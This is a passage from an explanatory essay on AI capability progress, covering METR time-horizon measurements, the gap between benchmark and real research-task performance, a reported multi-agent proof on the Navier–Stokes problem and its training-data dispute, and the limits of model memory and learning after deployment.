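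These findings are compatible. When a model trains briefly on problems it can sometimes solve, it mainly learns to solve them more reliably. Longer training can build on those successes. The model may start to solve a problem that was out of reach at first, perhaps in one attempt in a hundred, and training can then reward the successful attempts. Nearly all the models in the public studies were small, and none of the results show how much the leading companies gain from much longer training.

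Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability for an agent, because small errors add up over many steps. A base model might be able to do every step of a long task but not reliably finish the whole task.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures the combined result of all this training with time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long human experts take over each task. It then fits a curve that predicts how likely an AI agent is to succeed at a task of any given length. The time horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half of the time. In a simple form, the curve is:

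p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the chance of success is 80% for a one-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty in expert time, and the agent itself may finish in minutes.

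*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest figures on 20 November. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of the tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

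AI performs worse when answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that this may not apply to work that is hard to verify. This weakness could come from a lack of suitable rewards, since all these models were trained on plenty of philosophy.

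Agents also score lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The writer Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

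If the agents complete slightly fewer than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their horizon on this work is probably between two and three hours, which is far below 27. But part of the difference may come from missing information, because daily work often depends on things nobody wrote down, such as why a colleague rejected an earlier design, while a test has to include everything the agent needs. Both measures improved quickly during 2026.

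### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that such a flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning roughly that speeds become infinite.

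Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports that about 10,000 agents worked in groups on different versions of the problem. Some groups looked for a proof and others for a counterexample, and they could share what they found. They reached the solution after 88 hours, having exchanged about 2.7 million messages and written some 130 billion tokens. That is an average of 13 million tokens per agent, or about as much text as a hundred novels. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

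According to KSL, the agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars".

When Lean can check a proof in full, pass@k is useful for finding proofs as well as for measuring models. If 10,000 agents each have a one in 3,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one will succeed about 96% of the time, and Lean can identify the correct proof. But the Lean translation came only at the end. During the 88 hours, the agents had to judge for themselves which ideas deserved more work, the kind of decision the 2011 program leaves to its user.

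OpenAI has published the proof, the Lean code and these facts about the search. It describes the model as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but has not said how it trained the model or how much reinforcement learning it used. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much prediction, reinforcement learning and the number of agents each contributed to the result.

The training data is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says its agents did not see the work before it was public, but KSL also quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that de-identified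 data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

Other companies are no more open. METR studied AI-driven research at Anthropic using 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, including information about how it trains its models. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing from the public version of the study.

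### Lasting memory

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so whatever it learns in one conversation is unavailable in the next unless software saves that information and adds it to the prompt.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what the software carried over between moves. This suggests that getting a model to learn from earlier events is mostly a matter of engineering. The model doesn't need a new kind of memory, as long as the software gives it a record of what happened.

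The model does need to choose what to record, because the software cannot put everything back into its input. A person hears and reads roughly 11 million words a year, and even a model that can take in a million tokens at once could fit less than a month of them. Judging whether a note will be useful later is partly prediction, since it requires guessing what will come up. Reinforcement learning can train a model to write useful notes by rewarding the work that depends on them. But a game lasts minutes or hours, so doing well at one is weak evidence that a model could keep useful notes through years in a job.

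### Learning after deployment

A person who joins a company keeps getting better at the work for months. A model can learn a lot from the text it is given, as GPT-3 did from a few examples, and it can use notes from earlier tasks. But doing the work doesn't change the model's parameters the way practice changes a person's habits.

A language model's makers can retrain it on what it has experienced, but according to studies that Cai and colleagues cite, training on new material can make a model lose earlier knowledge and reasoning skills if the mixture of data isn't right. Including old material reduces this loss but makes every update more expensive.

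Some learning does happen after deployment, since OpenAI's admission about de-identified data means that what users teach one model can carry over to a later one. But this happens between versions and combines the experience of many users. An accountant who corrects the same mistake every week would like the model to stop making it by the following week, without waiting for the next version.

An ideal predictor wouldn't have this problem. Solomonoff's method has no separate training phase, because each prediction uses every observation so far. Karnofsky's prediction function also takes its data as an input on each run, so a user could add last week's corrections and run it again. If it used small amounts of new data as well as the human algorithm does, it would then predict what the accountant wants about as well as a new colleague would after the same week.

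By that standard, current models fall short partly in prediction itself, because they need far more examples than people to learn something new. Sutskever made this a central criticism in 2025, when he said that models generalise much worse than people. Forgetting is a problem with the methods that update the parameters. Even a model that learned perfectly from whatever it was given would need somebody to decide what it should practise, unless its training had also taught it to seek its own experience, as Sutton wants.
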